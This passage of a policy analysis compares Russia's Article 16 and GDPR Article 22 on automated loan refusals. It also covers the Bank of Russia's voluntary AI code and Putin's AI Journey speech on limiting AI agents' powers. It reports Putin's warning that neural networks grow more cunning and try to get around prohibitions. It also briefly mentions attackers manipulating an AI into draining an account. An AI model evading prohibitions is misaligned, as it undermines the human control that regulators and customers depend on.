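The closest European equivalent is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law.

| | Russia, Article 16 | EU, Article 22 and related articles |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Bans solely automated decisions with legal or similar effects | Gives people a right not to be subject to them |
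| Exceptions | Written consent, or a federal law with safeguards | Explicit consent, necessity for a contract, or a law with safeguards |
| Information | How the organisation decides, the possible consequences, how to defend one's rights | That the decision is automated, the logic involved, the likely consequences |
| Challenge | An objection, with an answer within 30 days | Human intervention, a chance to put one's case and to contest the decision |

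On paper the Russian rule is stricter than the GDPR about when AI may decide, because it has no exception for contracts, but it offers weaker protection after the decision. Article 16 obliges the bank to consider an objection but doesn't require a *person* to do so. When a bank relies on consent or a contract to let AI refuse a loan, the GDPR lets the applicant insist on human intervention. That right is more useful to the 37% of Sber's respondents who put access to a human specialist first.

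The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Article 22 clearly covers loans. European data protection authorities also hold that token human review doesn't exempt a decision from the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a loan officer who confirms two hundred refusals in an hour wouldn't meet that standard.

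In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This closes a gap in which the agency could claim that it only produced a score, and the bank that it only followed one, so that neither admitted to making the decision. By the same reasoning, an AI that formally only recommends may in practice be making the decision. The text of Article 16 includes no such clarification.

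### The central bank's voluntary code

The Bank of Russia's code of ethics for AI in finance gives Russian customers somewhat broader protection, if their bank follows it. The Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) lists human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. Under the code, financial companies should tell clients when they are dealing with AI, let them refuse it, and regularly check the quality of their AI.

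A right to refuse AI would address much of the worry about consent, because a customer could use it without giving up the loan. But the code is advisory, and it mentions refusing an *interaction* with AI, which fits a chatbot better than a scoring model. A customer can ask to speak to an employee and never learn that the employee is reading out an automated rejection.

Кузнецов (2025), in the trade magazine *Банковское обозрение*, contrasts this soft approach with the EU's AI Act, a binding law. The Act classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and therefore requires human oversight. The Bank of Russia plans to keep its approach. After consulting the industry on its paper about AI in the financial market, it concluded that soft regulation would be one of the main directions, according to its *AI in finance* (2026). It believes the market already follows the code.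 The companies it consulted have an interest in agreeing, and customers who were refused loans may disagree.

There is a reasonable case for the soft approach. The biggest banks moved to automated scoring before the code existed, and suddenly requiring human review of every refusal would delay many loans. It is also unclear whether review would improve the decisions, since people in the trials often replaced good advice with bad judgement. These objections are weaker against a right to review *on request*, which only some customers would use.

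The Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026), published in June, recommends that an employee confirm high-risk operations such as payments when AI carries them out, because an attacker who manipulates the AI could empty an account. The regulator has settled for much less than human confirmation when a loan is refused. This is slightly strange for the customer, since the loss from a risky payment may be visible within minutes, while the loss from a refused loan is usually invisible to everyone except the applicant.

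The central bank has also suggested that explaining to customers how AI reaches credit-scoring decisions could widen access to finance. It made the suggestion in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. An applicant who learns that existing debts caused a refusal can pay some off and try again. An explanation would be more useful than the bare refusal that the consumer credit law permits, and it doesn't require a person to make the decision.

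### Putin's speech at AI Journey

The survey's results came out on the morning of 26 November. That evening, Vladimir Putin told Sber's AI Journey conference that Russia should define the limits of AI agents' powers, including which steps they can't take without human control and participation. This sounds like what the respondents wanted. According to Vesti, which quotes his remarks, he also warned that neural networks are getting smarter and more cunning and even try to get around prohibitions.

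An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as placing an order. According to Kommersant, Putin said that such agents already enter into contracts and make payments, and so are becoming participants in business. He proposed liability insurance for AI mistakes, covering both the developer and the service that uses the system. Russia has required similar insurance on a small scale since 2024. Companies testing technology under its experimental legal regimes must insure themselves against harm they cause, including harm from AI.

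Insurance would help a customer whose agent paid the wrong person, but it wouldn't put a human in charge of the decision.

In the same speech, Putin said the state should protect citizens, businesses and critical infrastructure but should not impose excessive bans or try to block technology, Vesti reported. He also wanted to update the national AI strategy, which runs to 2036. The two parts of the speech are compatible, because a short list of actions reserved for people would still allow AI to do everything else. The effect of the list would depend on which actions it included.

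Officials had made similar statements in the preceding weeks. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said on 6 October that the authorities and business must limit AI agents' powers so that the agents work predictably, RIA Novosti reported. Putin called for international rules on AI at the Valdai discussion club that autumn and said that a human must have the last word, according to Life.ru. Taken literally, the Valdai remark is stricter than the November speech and would rule out most of Sber's retail lending.

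At the end of November, the limits had not yet been written. Putin conceded that there wasn't yet enough experience of resolving disputes between people and intelligent systems. He asked digital platforms, banks, business associations and the industry's AI alliance to agree on rules and propose them to the government. Sber could take part as a bank, an operator of digital platforms and a co-founder of the alliance.

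*The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), published on the alliance's ethics site, already includes autonomous solutions among 42 ethical issues. The people who build these systems know best where those systems fail, but a bank that plans to lend to individuals with no human involvement from the start of 2027 is unlikely to propose that only a person may refuse a loan. Putin's list of drafters, at least as Life.ru and Kommersant give it, includes no patients' or borrowers' organisation.

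The speech may not affect lending. By the next day, according to a headline in Vedomosti (2026), the Economic Development Ministry had proposed rules for deals concluded on behalf of AI agents. Such rules would most naturally apply to an agent that takes out a loan for a customer. The lender's scoring model, which decides whether the customer gets the loan, would remain under Article 16 and the voluntary code.
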